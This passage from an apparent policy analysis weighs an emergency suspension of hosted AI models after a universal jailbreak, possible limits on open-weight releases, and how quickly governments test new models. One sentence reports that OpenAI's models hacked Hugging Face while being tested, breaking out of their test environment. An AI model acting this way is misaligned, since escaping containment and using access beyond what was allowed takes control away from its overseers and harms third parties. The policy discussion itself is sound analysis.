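The compliance factor is high only while the hosted model's safeguards work. If someone found a universal jailbreak for the strongest hosted model, that model might help with 90 percent of harmful requests. An open-weight model that always helps would then have a compliance factor of only about 1.1. With a capability factor of 0.42, its hazard ratio would be less than 0.5, so withdrawing the hosted model would reduce harm even if every attacker switched to the open-weight model. The provider could restore the hosted model after fixing the jailbreak. This scenario is the strongest argument for a short emergency suspension, and the US government seems to have feared something close to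 it in June 2026.

Hosted frontier models can also do harm without a malicious user. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and a model too weak to break out of its test environment could not have done that.

Governments may restrict the most capable open-weight models too. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are considered risky, China will not want them to be open either. If he is right, the most capable models may stay closed everywhere, and fewer people will have a dangerous substitute. An agreement between governments would then cover the suppliers of the substitute, as the Montreal Protocol did. But China might judge the risk differently, or decide that the commercial advantage of open models outweighs it.

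Such a limit would have to take effect before a developer publishes the weights, so governments would need test results quickly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the government then left the results unused for months. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot introduced the model and four days before it planned to publish the weights.
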